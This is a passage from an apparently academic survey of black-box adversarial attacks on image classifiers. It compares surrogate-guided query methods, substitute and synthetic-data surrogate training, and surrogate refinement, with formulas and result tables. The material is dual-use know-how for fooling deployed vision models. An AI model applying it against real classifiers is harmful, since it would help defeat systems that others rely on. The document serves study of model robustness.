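For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels (d = 150,528) and 50 probes per step, the attacker should ignore the prior if the alignment is below about 0.0026, which is what a random direction would typically achieve. Above about 0.026, the attacker should follow the surrogate's gradient and make no random probes at that step. Between these limits, the best weight rises slowly and then steeply, from 0.011 at an alignment of 0.01 to 0.025 at 0.02 and 0.17 at 0.025. An attacker who splits the weight evenly will therefore rely on the surrogate far too much over most of this range. More probes per step lower the best weight because they give the attacker better information from the target.

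To apply the rule, the attacker has to estimate α without seeing the target's gradient. One query along v measures how steeply the target's loss rises in that direction. The attacker also needs the length of the target's gradient, which a few random probes can estimate. A random direction captures on average 1/d of the gradient's squared length, so the average of the squared slopes, multiplied by d, estimates the squared length. Cheng and colleagues used ten probes and repeated the measurement only every ten steps, because the length changes slowly.

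The P-RGF experiments used untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries over successful attacks. In the last two columns, the attacker drew the random directions as coarse patterns of 50 by 50 blocks and enlarged them to image size, which shrinks the search space.

| Target | No surrogate | λ fixed at 0.5 | Best λ | Coarse patterns, no surrogate | Coarse patterns, best λ |
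|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 1,119 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 710 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 635 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

With the best weight, the surrogate saved 43% to 61% of the queries. The saving was largest on the ResNet-50, whose design is closest to the surrogate's. A fixed weight of 0.5 saved at most 15%. Success rates were above 96% throughout.

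The surrogate saved a smaller share of queries, between 29% and 46%, once the attacker used coarse patterns, which made the baseline stronger. On VGG-16, a rival attack with no surrogate needed an average of 278 queries, fewer than the 331 for P-RGF without coarse patterns, but it succeeded on 94.9% of images and P-RGF on 99.6%. The averages cover only successful attacks, which favours a method that fails on images that need many queries, so this comparison probably overstates the rival's efficiency.

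Cheng and colleagues also measured the alignment during attacks on Inception-v3 and found that it fell as the attack went on, as did the best weight to give the surrogate. A surrogate is thus most useful in the first steps, and an attacker who gives it the same weight throughout will waste queries later.

### What a nearly perpendicular gradient is worth

These savings seem to conflict with Suya and colleagues' finding that the surrogate's and target's gradients were nearly perpendicular on MNIST and CIFAR-10. An earlier study had reported the same for ImageNet. Suya and colleagues concluded that simply combining the two gradients was not feasible. They knew of the P-RGF result but pointed out that it covered only untargeted attacks.

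A surrogate can save many queries even when the cosine between its gradient and the target's is close to zero, because an attacker without a surrogate has to guess which directions to probe. An image with d colour values has d directions at right angles to one another, and if these are chosen at random, each accounts on average for 1/d of the squared length of the target's gradient. If the attacker probes q of them, the best resulting estimate of the gradient has an expected squared cosine of q/d with the true one. A surrogate's gradient with cosine α is as good as this estimate when α² = q/d, so it replaces α²d probes.

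The table applies this to an image with 150,528 colour values. The last two columns are for an attacker who uses 50 queries on a step, one along the surrogate's gradient and 49 in random directions at right angles to it, so the two contributions to the squared alignment add.

| Alignment | Angle between gradients | Random probes it is worth | Probes needed to match the 50 queries without a surrogate | Saving |
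|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87.1° | 376 | 425 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 89.4° | 15 | 64 | 22% |
| 0.005 | 89.7° | 4 | 53 | 5% |
| 0.0026 | 89.9° | 1 | 50 | None |

The largest alignment saves most of the queries and the smallest saves none, even though all four angles would look like right angles on a graph.

The number of values in an image matters as much as the alignment. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an alignment (cosine) of 0.05 is worth about 8 probes there, while on an MNIST digit with 784 pixels it is worth 2. Suya and colleagues measured gradients on these two datasets, where an alignment near zero leaves little to gain. Cheng and colleagues worked on ImageNet, where the same alignment is worth about 50 times as much as on CIFAR-10. The weight given to the surrogate direction matters too, since even on ImageNet an even split between surrogate and random directions wasted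 most of the benefit.

The surrogate's gradient helps with targeted attacks, but it saves a smaller share of the queries than in untargeted ones. Tashiro and colleagues ran P-RGF against an ImageNet ResNet-50, with a ResNet-34 as the surrogate. Under the ℓ2 norm, P-RGF reduced the average number of queries from 633 to 211 in untargeted attacks, but only from 3,141 to 2,296 in targeted ones. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it raised the targeted success rate within 10,000 queries from 25.0% to 65.3%.

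A surrogate's value depends on the square of its alignment, so a modest loss of alignment reduces that value sharply. Suppose a surrogate trained on the same kind of photographs as the target has an alignment of 0.05, and another, trained on less similar images, has an alignment of 0.01. The second surrogate's gradient is worth 15 probes, 96% fewer than the first's 376. At an alignment of 0.005, the gradient is worth about 4 probes, and P-RGF uses about 2 queries per step just to estimate the alignment. These alignments are illustrative, but the arithmetic suggests that poor overlap can remove nearly all of the saving even when the surrogate is still better than a random guess.

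The calculation covers a single step on a linear approximation of the loss, with exact scores from the target. It doesn't set a limit on how many queries a good starting point can save, because PGD takes many steps on the surrogate before the attacker queries the target. Even when the surrogate is too weak to guide individual steps, testing a finished image may be worth one query.

### When the target returns only a label

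With label feedback, the attacker cannot measure a small change in the loss, so one family of attacks measures distance instead. The attacker picks a direction from the original image, finds how far they must go before the label changes, and adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. Finding the distance takes several queries because the attacker narrows it down by binary search. Checking whether a slightly different direction is better takes only one query, in which the attacker submits the image at the current distance along the new direction and sees whether the label is still wrong.

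A label probe gives only a sign, better or worse. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* that with q such probes, the expected squared alignment between the estimated and true gradients of the distance is (1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1). For large q, this is about 64% of what q probes achieve with full scores. A surrogate therefore saves more queries when the target returns only labels. On an ImageNet picture, a surrogate with an alignment of 0.05 replaces 376 score probes or about 590 label probes.

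Ma and colleagues proposed two ways to add the surrogate. Prior-Sign-OPT tests the surrogate's gradient alongside the random directions and gives each a plus or a minus. This underuses a good surrogate, because its gradient counts no more than any random direction. For a CIFAR-10 image and 200 probes, the method beats unaided search only when the alignment is between about 0.014 and 0.611. Prior-OPT combines the random directions into one, then uses extra queries to measure how much the distance changes along it and along the surrogate's gradient. The surrogate then counts in proportion to how well it works on the target.

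The table shows the average ℓ2 distance between the original images and the adversarial images produced by the untargeted attacks, over 1,000 ImageNet images. Smaller distances are better. Sign-OPT is the unaided attack. The Swin Transformer and ViT are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. ResNets are convolutional networks, and ConViT combines features of both designs.

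| Target | Surrogates for Prior-OPT | Sign-OPT, 2,000 queries | Prior-OPT, 2,000 queries | Sign-OPT, 10,000 queries | Prior-OPT, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 21.2 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Swin Transformer | ResNet-50 | 53.4 | 39.4 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Swin Transformer | ResNet-50, ConViT | 53.4 | 18.0 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| ViT | ResNet-50, ConViT | 25.3 | 11.3 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

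When the surrogate and target were both ResNets, the guided attack came closer in 2,000 queries than the attack without a surrogate did in 5,000. A ResNet-50 as the only surrogate helped a little at first against the two transformers, but hardly at all by the end. On ViT, the attack finished slightly worse than it did with no surrogate. All of these models were trained on ImageNet, so a difference in architecture can cancel the query savings even when the training data match.

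Targeted attacks on ViT went even worse. After 20,000 queries, Prior-OPT with both surrogates reached an average distance of 12.7, while unaided search reached 8.3. Prior-Sign-OPT, which relies less on the surrogates, reached 7.5, slightly better than unaided search. One likely reason is that a direction leading to the chosen class in the target model may lead to a different class in the surrogate. The attacker must then compute the surrogate's gradient for a substitute class, which may have little to do with the chosen one.

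Ma and colleagues also tested the Small-Query Black-Box Attack (SQBA), a label attack from 2024 that uses one surrogate and sets its weight by trial and error. They report that Prior-OPT is clearly better than every rival in untargeted attacks, but their figures show an exception when queries are scarce. After 1,000 queries against ViT, SQBA with ConViT reached an average distance of 12.9, compared with 26.5 for Prior-OPT with two surrogates. By 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT was ahead, at 3.6 to 4.5. Starting Prior-OPT from a PGD image made on the surrogate improved its early results against some targets, as one would expect from the hybrid attack.

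The older ODS method did better when the target returned only labels than it had against the Square Attack. Tashiro and colleagues used their four surrogates to choose directions for the Boundary Attack, which needs only labels and moves along the target's decision boundary. After 10,000 queries, the median distance was 0.57 with the surrogates and 4.30 without them. The best competing attack reached 1.79, but here too the competitors had no surrogates.

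A good starting point can also save label queries. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) builds a perturbation with CLIP, a public model trained to match pictures with captions, and uses it to start a label-only attack called Sign Flip. Against an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, this cut the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350. Half the images needed at most 12 queries, so the other half must have averaged about 4,700. As with the hybrid attack, much of the saving came from images that needed little further search after the starting perturbation. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels, so this is a harder test of a surrogate than most.

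In nearly all the other experiments, the surrogate and target had the same training set and classes, so Jalwana and colleagues' objection to transfer research applies equally to these query counts. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a newer method, DifAttack, which trains a network on pairs of original and attacked images to separate the features that fool a classifier from those that a person sees. The attacker then uses queries only on the features that fool the classifier. According to the same paper, many methods of this kind still need either a surrogate whose attacks transfer or extra training before the attack can begin.

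## Retraining the surrogate on the target's answers

The attacks in the previous section use the target's answers to improve one image at a time and leave the surrogate unchanged. An attacker can also train the surrogate on those answers. Queries made for one image may then reduce the number needed to attack later images, and a surrogate that started with the wrong training data may begin to behave more like one trained on the right data.

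### Training a surrogate from scratch

The earliest method of this kind, substitute training, needs no pretrained surrogate. As Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, the attacker collects a few images of the right general kind, such as ten of each digit, and has the target label them. The attacker trains a network on those labels, uses it to make altered copies of the images, has the target label the copies and trains again on the larger set. Each altered copy is

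x′ = x + λ · sign(∇F_c(x))

where c is the class that the target gave x, F_c is the surrogate's output for that class, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The copy moves in the direction in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, because a few extra labels there should reveal most about the target's boundary. A positive λ makes the surrogate more confident in class c. Switching the sign of λ every few rounds, which sends the copies the other way, produced a closer match to the target.

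Every round doubles the number of images, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues alter only κ randomly chosen images per round after the first σ rounds. For n starting images and ρ rounds, this lowers the number of queries from n · 2^ρ to n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With n = 100, ρ = 6, σ = 3 and κ = 400, the attack needs 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

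The main test used a digit classifier that an online service had trained automatically on 50,000 MNIST images, without revealing its architecture or parameters. One surrogate started from 150 MNIST test images, and another from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the first classified 81.2% of unused MNIST digits correctly and the second 67.0%. With a perturbation budget of 0.3 on the same 0-to-1 scale, the target misclassified 84.24% of images attacked with the first surrogate and 78.72% with the second. About 5 points of each figure are probably ordinary mistakes, since the target's accuracy was 95% without an attack.

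The trackpad digits show how queries can partly make up for a difference in training data. The surrogate never saw an MNIST image, but the target learned its boundaries from MNIST, so every label the target gave to a trackpad digit carried some information about MNIST. The label for a clearly drawn seven adds little, because a person would have given the same one. Labels for the altered copies are more informative because classifiers trained on different digits could label those copies differently.

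The queried images still have to resemble the target's data somewhat. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn. The trackpad surrogate also did 5.5 points worse than the one that started from MNIST, but it had a third fewer starting images, which may explain part of the gap. Papernot and colleagues did not train a surrogate on the same images with human labels, so their results don't show how much the target's labels added.

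A second test, on 43 kinds of traffic sign, suggests that an attacker does not need an accurate surrogate. A surrogate that started from 500 images reached 60.1% accuracy, and two that started from 1,000 reached 71.4%. Adversarial images made with the less accurate surrogate fooled the target at least as often as those made with the other two. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, the success rates for all three were between 64% and 69%.

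### Training on synthetic images alone

*DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for real images. A generator network turns random numbers into a batch of images, which the target labels. The surrogate trains to minimise d, the distance between its answers and the target's. The generator trains to minimise e^(−d), which shrinks as d grows, so it learns to produce images on which the two models disagree.

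A generator trained this way may produce images from only a few classes. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave it a separate branch for each class and added a penalty for images that the surrogate assigned to a class other than the branch's own. The penalty relies on the surrogate because the attacker cannot compute the target's gradient, although the target would classify the images more accurately.

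A surrogate trained only on synthetic images and the target's scores for them classified 97.8% of real MNIST digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 25.2% with scores and 20.4% with labels alone, where guessing gives 10%. Even so, with a single gradient step, the score-trained surrogate fooled a CIFAR-10 target on 39.6% of images, compared with 39.1% for a surrogate of the same architecture trained on the target's own training set and using the same step size. With PGD, the surrogate trained on real data fooled the target more often, on 35.4% of images compared with 29.1%, although its perturbations were slightly smaller.

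The surrogate's architecture mattered more than access to real data. Against the same VGG-16 target, a VGG-13 trained on synthetic images raised PGD's success rate to 56.1%, while a ResNet-18 lowered it to 10.0%. The results were also erratic, since the one-step attack succeeded on only 6.9% of images with the VGG-13.

This method needs many queries. Against a simple digit classifier, the surrogate's success rate levelled off after 2 million queries when the target returned scores and after 20 million when it returned labels. The Boundary Attack, which uses no surrogate, needed about 671 label queries per image on the same target. An attacker would therefore have to attack about 30,000 images before the label-trained surrogate saved any queries.

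Training on the target's answers produced a better surrogate than training on the target's own kind of data. An iterative attack similar to PGD fooled the digit classifier 98.4% of the time with a surrogate trained on the target's labels and 66.3% with one trained on MNIST. A surrogate trained on shared data learns the features that any classifier would learn from them, while one trained on the target's answers can also learn the target's individual quirks. This target probably had many, since it classified only 91.9% of MNIST digits correctly.

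Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, use a generator as the surrogate. They train it to produce realistic images close to the target's decision boundaries, spread over as many pairs of classes as possible. An ordinary surrogate, trained to copy the target's answers, guides this training. To attack a photograph, they search the generator's output for the most similar image from another class, and the attack succeeds if that image is within the perturbation budget.

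The table compares the three methods. The last two columns come from Moraffah and Liu, who gave each method 1 million training queries and ran untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 VGG-16.

| Method | Real images needed | Queries in the original digit tests | CIFAR-10 success, scores | CIFAR-10 success, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute training | 100 to 150 | 6,400 to 9,600 | 18.1% | 18.5% |
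| DaST | None | 2 million scores or 20 million labels | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| Generative surrogate | Yes, number not stated | – | 92.3% | 88.9% |

Substitute training did much worse on small photographs than on digits, even with over 100 times as many queries. The limit of 1 million queries may have hurt DaST's results, since it needed more than that even for digits. The generative surrogate's lead is harder to interpret because its generator learns from real images what realistic ones look like, and the paper's main text does not specify which real images were used. If they were CIFAR-10 training images, part of the lead over DaST comes from access to the target's data.

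Moraffah and Liu also trained an ordinary surrogate on images from their generator and attacked it with PGD, which succeeded 73.9% of the time when the target returned scores. They report identical PGD results for two different pairs of targets, so at least one set must be mislabelled. Their claim that the generative attack takes a single step understates the work, because finding the most similar image requires a search over the generator's inputs for every class, although that search uses no queries.

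### Tuning a pretrained surrogate

A pretrained surrogate should need far fewer answers, because it can already do most of the task. Suya and colleagues tested this in 2019 as part of their hybrid attack, which starts each query search from an adversarial example that failed to transfer. Each search produces images with the target's answers, so retraining on them requires no extra queries. The researchers kept the images produced by steps along the estimated gradient and discarded the random probes, which provide less information about the boundary.

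The tuning set began with the 1,000 images under attack and their correct labels. The researchers added by-products of the attack as it went on, and retrained the surrogates on the set after every 50 images on MNIST and every 100 on CIFAR-10. If the set grew larger than the standard training set (60,000 images for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10), they used a random sample of that size. They did not try ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation.

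The table shows transfer rates on 1,000 fresh images and the average number of queries per adversarial example. As before, attacks on normal models were targeted and those on robust models were untargeted. In the fourth column, the searches that supplied the by-products started from the original images instead of failed transfers.

| Target and search | Transfer before tuning | Transfer after tuning | Transfer after tuning, original starts | Queries without tuning | Queries with tuning |
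|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST normal, AutoZOOM | 60.6% | 74.7% | 64.4% | 282 | 194 |
| MNIST normal, NES | 60.6% | 76.9% | 77.9% | 1,000 | 671 |
| MNIST robust, AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 49,776 | 42,755 |
| MNIST robust, NES | 3.4% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 69,275 | 51,429 |
| CIFAR-10 normal, AutoZOOM | 65.6% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 276 | 459 |
| CIFAR-10 normal, NES | 65.6% | 40.7% | 33.4% | 340 | 427 |
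| CIFAR-10 robust, AutoZOOM | 9.4% | 10.1% | 8.8% | 2,532 | 2,564 |
| CIFAR-10 robust, NES | 9.4% | 10.7% | 9.3% | 7,317 | 7,303 |

On the normal MNIST target, tuning reduced the number of queries by about a third and raised the attack's success rate. On the normal CIFAR-10 target, it damaged good surrogates, which increased the number of queries by 66% with AutoZOOM and 26% with NES. The increase would presumably have been larger if the attacker had used the damaged surrogates on more images. Tuning made almost no difference against the robust CIFAR-10 target.

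Suya and colleagues say they do not clearly understand the failure. They suspect that the by-products are too alike, since hundreds may be slight variations on one photograph. They also cite earlier evidence that digit classifiers learn well from unusual examples, while classifiers of natural photographs learn better from typical ones.

Forgetting is another possible explanation. A network trained on new data tends to lose what it learned from old data unless some of the old data is kept in the training set. The CIFAR-10 surrogates were presumably trained on the standard 50,000 photographs, but the tuning set contained only 1,000 ordinary photographs, and the by-products soon outnumbered them.

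AutoZOOM uses two queries per step, one of them a random probe, and averaged 1,117 queries per CIFAR-10 image when it started from the original photograph. Excluding the probes, that makes about 560 by-products per image, or 56,000 before the first round of tuning. By the last round, a random sample of 50,000 images would have contained at most about 90 original photographs.

The damage also grew with the number of by-products. NES did less harm than AutoZOOM, and it should leave fewer by-products for a similar number of queries because it uses more probes on each step. Starting from failed transfers shortened the searches and reduced the harm with both attacks. This pattern fits either explanation, because a larger set of by-products is more repetitive and also leaves less room for ordinary photographs.

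Similar dilution did no such damage on MNIST, so a shortage of original images cannot fully explain the damage on CIFAR-10. But digits are much simpler than photographs. In the 2016 experiment, 150 digits and their altered copies were enough to train a classifier from scratch to 81% accuracy, whereas 1,000 photographs of animals and vehicles teach a network far less about CIFAR-10. A surrogate tuned on MNIST could therefore use the tuning set to relearn whatever it forgot, which a surrogate tuned on CIFAR-10 could not do.

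Training the surrogates for just as long on only the 1,000 original photographs, without the by-products, could separate the two explanations. If their transfer rate still collapsed, forgetting would be the main cause, and if it held up, the by-products would be. Measuring the surrogates' accuracy on ordinary photographs after tuning would also help, but Suya and colleagues report neither result. They suggest mixing in more ordinary images or keeping some of the surrogates fixed, either of which would limit both forgetting and repetition.

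Tuning might also have made the surrogates robust, since it trained them on perturbed images that the target mostly still classified correctly. In the MNIST experiments with NES, PGD's success against the surrogates fell from 96.6% to 25.2%. Attacks from robust surrogates transfer poorly to normal CIFAR-10 targets. But the pair of robust surrogates in the same study fooled the robust CIFAR-10 target 40.7% of the time, while the tuned surrogates stayed near 10%. Tuning therefore cannot have made them robust surrogates as good as that pair.

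An attacker can benefit when the surrogate forgets what it learned earlier. This probably happens in the LGV attack, where further training makes a robust surrogate much better at attacking normal targets.

### Fitting changes in confidence

Images queried during an attack that differ only slightly are a poor source of class labels, but they help estimate how steeply the target's output changes. If two nearly identical images receive different confidence values, the difference shows the slope in the direction from one image to the other. Yang, Jiang and colleagues based their LeBA attack on this idea in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020).

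LeBA extends SimBA++, an attack that does not update its surrogate. In most rounds, SimBA++ adds or subtracts a small smooth spot at one place in the image and keeps the change if the target's scores improve. It is more likely to pick places where the surrogate's gradient is large. Once every 20 rounds, it instead runs ten steps of a transfer attack on the surrogate and submits the result to the target. LeBA does the same, but retrains the surrogate whenever it has collected 24 pairs of images from the spot changes.

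Suppose a change Δ turns image x into x + Δ, and the target's probability for the correct class moves from P to P′. If Δ is small, the change in log-probability is approximately the target's gradient multiplied by Δ. The surrogate predicts a change of g · Δ, where g is the gradient of its own log-probability at x. The backward loss is the average over the pairs of

(g · Δ − γ(log P′ − log P))²

where γ is a scale factor. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the surrogate's parameters until its gradient predicts the observed changes. This requires differentiating the gradient itself, which standard software can do.

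For example, suppose the target's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.74, which changes its natural logarithm by −0.078, while the surrogate predicts a change of −0.020. With γ = 1, the error is 0.058 and the squared error is about 0.0034. Training would make the surrogate more sensitive to this change.

The scale factor γ allows for surrogates that are uniformly more or less sensitive than the target. Such a surrogate still gives the right direction, which is enough for the attack. Yang and colleagues estimate γ by dividing the total size of the surrogate's predicted changes by that of the observed changes, and blend each new estimate into a running average. In the example, that pair alone gives γ = 0.26 and removes the error.

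A second pair can reveal a real mismatch. Suppose the target's log-probability changes by only −0.010 for this pair, while the surrogate predicts −0.050. The estimate of γ from both pairs is 0.80, so the surrogate should have predicted −0.062 for the first pair and −0.008 for the second. It underestimated the first change and overestimated the second, by 0.042 each. No rescaling can correct both errors, so training has to change the direction of the surrogate's gradient.

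The forward loss is the squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the target's for the same image. If the surrogate gives 0.65 and the target gives 0.80, the forward loss is 0.0225. LeBA multiplies the forward loss by 0.01 before adding it to the backward loss.

LeBA differs from SimBA++ only in updating the surrogate, so comparing the two shows what refinement adds. The table gives average queries per success for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ2 budget of 16.4, a ResNet-152 surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries. The first column is for SimBA, which searches with smooth spots but has no surrogate.

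| Target | SimBA, no surrogate | SimBA++, fixed surrogate | LeBA, refined surrogate | Saving from refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 874.5 | 295.7 | 243.8 | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | 873.9 | 187.3 | 178.7 | 5% |
| VGG-16 | 423.3 | 166.0 | 145.5 | 12% |
| Inception-v4 | 1,149.8 | 420.2 | 347.4 | 17% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 1,516.1 | 555.1 | 514.2 | 7% |

The fixed surrogate provides most of the benefit. On Inception-v3, it accounts for 92% of the queries that LeBA saves over SimBA. Refinement helped least on the ResNet-50, perhaps because the ResNet-152 surrogate already resembles it. Success rates rose by less than a percentage point on every target. On VGG-16, the Square Attack needed 142.3 queries without a surrogate, slightly fewer than LeBA.

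Running the transfer attack for longer also saves queries. On Inception-v3, with each failure counted as 10,000 queries, refining the surrogate lowered the average from 373.3 queries to 302.3. Increasing each transfer attack from 10 to 15 steps lowered LeBA's average further, to 261.7. An attacker should therefore try more steps on the surrogate before deciding to retrain it.

On Inception-v3, the backward loss alone reduced the average to 257.8 queries and the forward loss alone to 276.8, while using both reduced it to 243.8. Yang and colleagues also tried keeping the surrogate fixed and training a second network to correct its gradient, but this saved only 9 queries. Adjusting a network that already has roughly the right gradient seems easier than learning the correction from scratch.

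The one test of whether a worse surrogate gains more from refinement, as might be expected, had mixed results. With VGG-16 as the surrogate against Inception-v3, LeBA, which refines the surrogate, needed 337.8 queries per success, and SimBA++, which does not, needed 336.6. LeBA succeeded on slightly more images, so its average query count was 8% lower when failures were included.

LeBA shows no sign of the forgetting that may have damaged the CIFAR-10 surrogates. After an attack on one set of 1,000 images, Yang and colleagues froze the surrogate and used it to attack a second set. These attacks needed 17% fewer queries than attacks with the original surrogate on Inception-v3, 2% fewer on VGG-16 and 11% to 12% fewer on the other three targets. The surrogate had therefore learned something general about each target that an attacker can use on new images.

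### Gradients, predictions and architecture

In *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways a surrogate can resemble its target. They measure gradient similarity by how well attacks transfer, while prediction similarity is how often the two models give similar outputs. Two accurate classifiers can agree on nearly every photograph even though attacks transfer badly between them. The CIFAR-10 surrogate from DaST, by contrast, had useful gradients despite its 25% accuracy.

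Their attack, QueryNet, uses both kinds of similarity. The attacker generates one candidate adversarial example from each of several surrogates and others from two versions of the Square Attack. The surrogates then predict how close each candidate comes to fooling the target, and the attacker submits only the most promising one. The prediction is a weighted sum of the surrogates' margins, where a margin is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class. The candidates improve when the surrogates' gradients are close to the target's, and fewer queries are wasted when their predictions are close too.

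QueryNet stores every answer and trains the surrogates to match the target's scores. It also changes their architecture with neural architecture search, which automatically chooses a network's operations and how to connect them. The surrogates start with random parameters and learn only from queries.

On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet target and an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 16/255, the Square Attack needed 53.1 queries on average and QueryNet needed 16.0. QueryNet needed 33.6 when its surrogate architectures were fixed, so architecture search accounted for nearly half of the saving. Part of that could be due to network size, because the fixed surrogates, two DenseNets and a ResNet-50, were larger than the ones the search produced and may have been harder to train on so few answers. With a tighter limit of 4/255, QueryNet needed only 20% fewer queries than the Square Attack.

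These averages depend on attacking many images together. Chen and colleagues attacked 10,000 test images at once, so 16 queries per image gave them about 160,000 answers for training the surrogates. An attacker with one image would have very few answers to train on. The attack also needs score feedback, because it keeps a change only if the target's confidence moves in the intended direction.

The ImageNet experiments show what a pretrained surrogate adds. Architecture search takes a lot of computation on large images, so Chen and colleagues trained the query-only surrogates once. They also ran QueryNet with three pretrained ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the average number of queries per success in untargeted attacks on 1,000 images.

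| Target and budget | Square Attack | QueryNet, surrogates trained on queries | QueryNet, pretrained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ℓ∞ 0.05 | 132.1 | 123.0 | 74.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, ℓ∞ 0.05 | 82.3 | 79.8 | 47.3 |
| MNASNet, ℓ∞ 0.05 | 26.8 | 24.0 | 13.5 |
| Inception-v3, ℓ2 5 | 528.7 | 518.6 | 263.5 |
| ResNeXt-101, ℓ2 5 | 630.6 | 481.8 | 196.0 |
| MNASNet, ℓ2 5 | 442.8 | 280.1 | 125.1 |

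Surrogates trained only on the target's answers saved 2% to 37%, while pretrained surrogates saved 43% to 72%. A thousand images are too few to train a network from scratch to distinguish 1,000 classes, whereas the pretrained surrogates had already learned from more than a million. The surrogates without pretraining might have improved with further rounds of training, as they did on CIFAR-10.

Chen and colleagues also reran LeBA with colour values rounded to whole steps from 0 to 255. This is more realistic because many attacks change colour values by fractions of a step, which an ordinary image file can't store. The target was an ImageNet ResNet-50 that classified 87.9% of unaltered images correctly, and the ℓ∞ budget was 16/255. Without rounding, SimBA++ reduced the model's accuracy to 4.0% and LeBA reduced it to 1.1%. With rounding, the figures were 29.0% and 11.9%.

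With rounding, LeBA's average rose to 538.8 queries per success, compared with 405.3 for SimBA++. LeBA also succeeded on many images where SimBA++ failed, and these probably needed more queries, which would raise its average. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, LeBA averages roughly 1,800 queries per image and SimBA++ roughly 3,600. Refinement therefore helped more under the realistic restriction than in the original experiments.

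### Refinement across a data gap

Most of these experiments do not test whether refinement can make up for different training data. LeBA's surrogates and targets were all trained on ImageNet, and the tuned surrogates in the hybrid attack were trained on the same dataset as their targets. QueryNet's query-only surrogates were trained without the target's training images, but the query images came from the benchmark's own test or validation set, so the distributions overlapped completely. In these cases refinement mostly corrected for differences in architecture and training, which may be why LeBA saved only a modest number of queries over a fixed surrogate.

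A gap between the two models' training data could make refinement more valuable, because the surrogate has more to learn, or less valuable, because the attacker's images may miss the regions where the surrogate is wrong. Results with the trackpad digits suggest that the target's answers can still help, at least for an easy task with ten well-known classes.

In the 2025 experiment by Jalwana and colleagues, which involved a harder task and surrogates trained on scraped photographs, the 5.1% improvement over pure transfer took 10,000 labelled images per class. Even a two-class surrogate therefore needed 20,000 answers from the target, twice the limit that most of the query attacks in the previous section had for a single image. An attacker would have to reuse the surrogate on many images to justify that many queries.

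## Learning a few parameters and keeping the surrogates fixed

An attacker can also leave the surrogates unchanged and use the target's outputs to set a few parameters that control how the attack uses the surrogates. Sometimes this is the only option, because the attacker cannot retrain the surrogates. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black Box Models* (2022), for example, considers an attacker who has a pretrained model but no training images.

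A few hundred answers can also estimate a few weights much more reliably than the parameters of a whole network. Suppose an attacker wants to weight 20 surrogates. If the target's loss were linear in the weights, about 20 well-chosen answers would determine them, and 300 would leave plenty to average out errors. A single ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters. Even if the target returned 1,000 scores per query, 300 answers would supply only one number for every 83 parameters. Many parameter settings would fit those answers equally well but behave differently on other images. LeBA could still improve a surrogate with few answers, presumably because the surrogate was already good and needed only small changes.

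### Searching for the right mix of surrogates

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, introduced a method of this kind called BASES. The attacker gives each surrogate a weight wᵢ, with no weight below zero and all of them adding up to 1, and runs PGD on the combined loss

w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + w_Nℓ_N

where ℓᵢ is the loss of surrogate i for the chosen wrong class. Different weights produce different perturbations, so the attacker searches over N weights instead of 150,000 colour values.

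The search begins with equal weights. If the first image fails, the attacker picks one surrogate and makes two images, one with that surrogate's weight raised slightly and one with it lowered slightly, rescaling the weights each time so that they add up to 1. The attacker submits both images, keeps the weights whose image had the lower loss on the target, and moves on to the next surrogate. Each update takes two queries and requires score feedback.

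Suppose an attacker has three surrogates, A, B and C, and the target resembles C. The surrogates' gradients have equal length and are at right angles to one another. Their alignments with the target's gradient are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. A single ℓ2 step with equal weights has an alignment of 0.404. Raising C's weight by 0.1 and rescaling increases the alignment to 0.442, and lowering it by 0.1 reduces the alignment to 0.349. The attacker cannot see these values, but the target's loss will be lower for the image made with the higher weight, so they keep that weight. The best weights are about 0.14, 0.14 and 0.71, with an alignment of 0.520. A and B keep some weight because each contributes a little of the target's gradient that C lacks.

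Cai and colleagues used 20 public ImageNet classifiers as surrogates and attacked three others on 1,000 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. They compared BASES with two other hybrid attacks, GFCS and TREMBA, and with a simple baseline, a transfer attack followed by the Square Attack. GFCS tries the surrogates' gradients as search directions, one surrogate at a time, and TREMBA searches over the inputs of a generator trained on surrogates. BASES used at most 50 queries per image and the others up to 500. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

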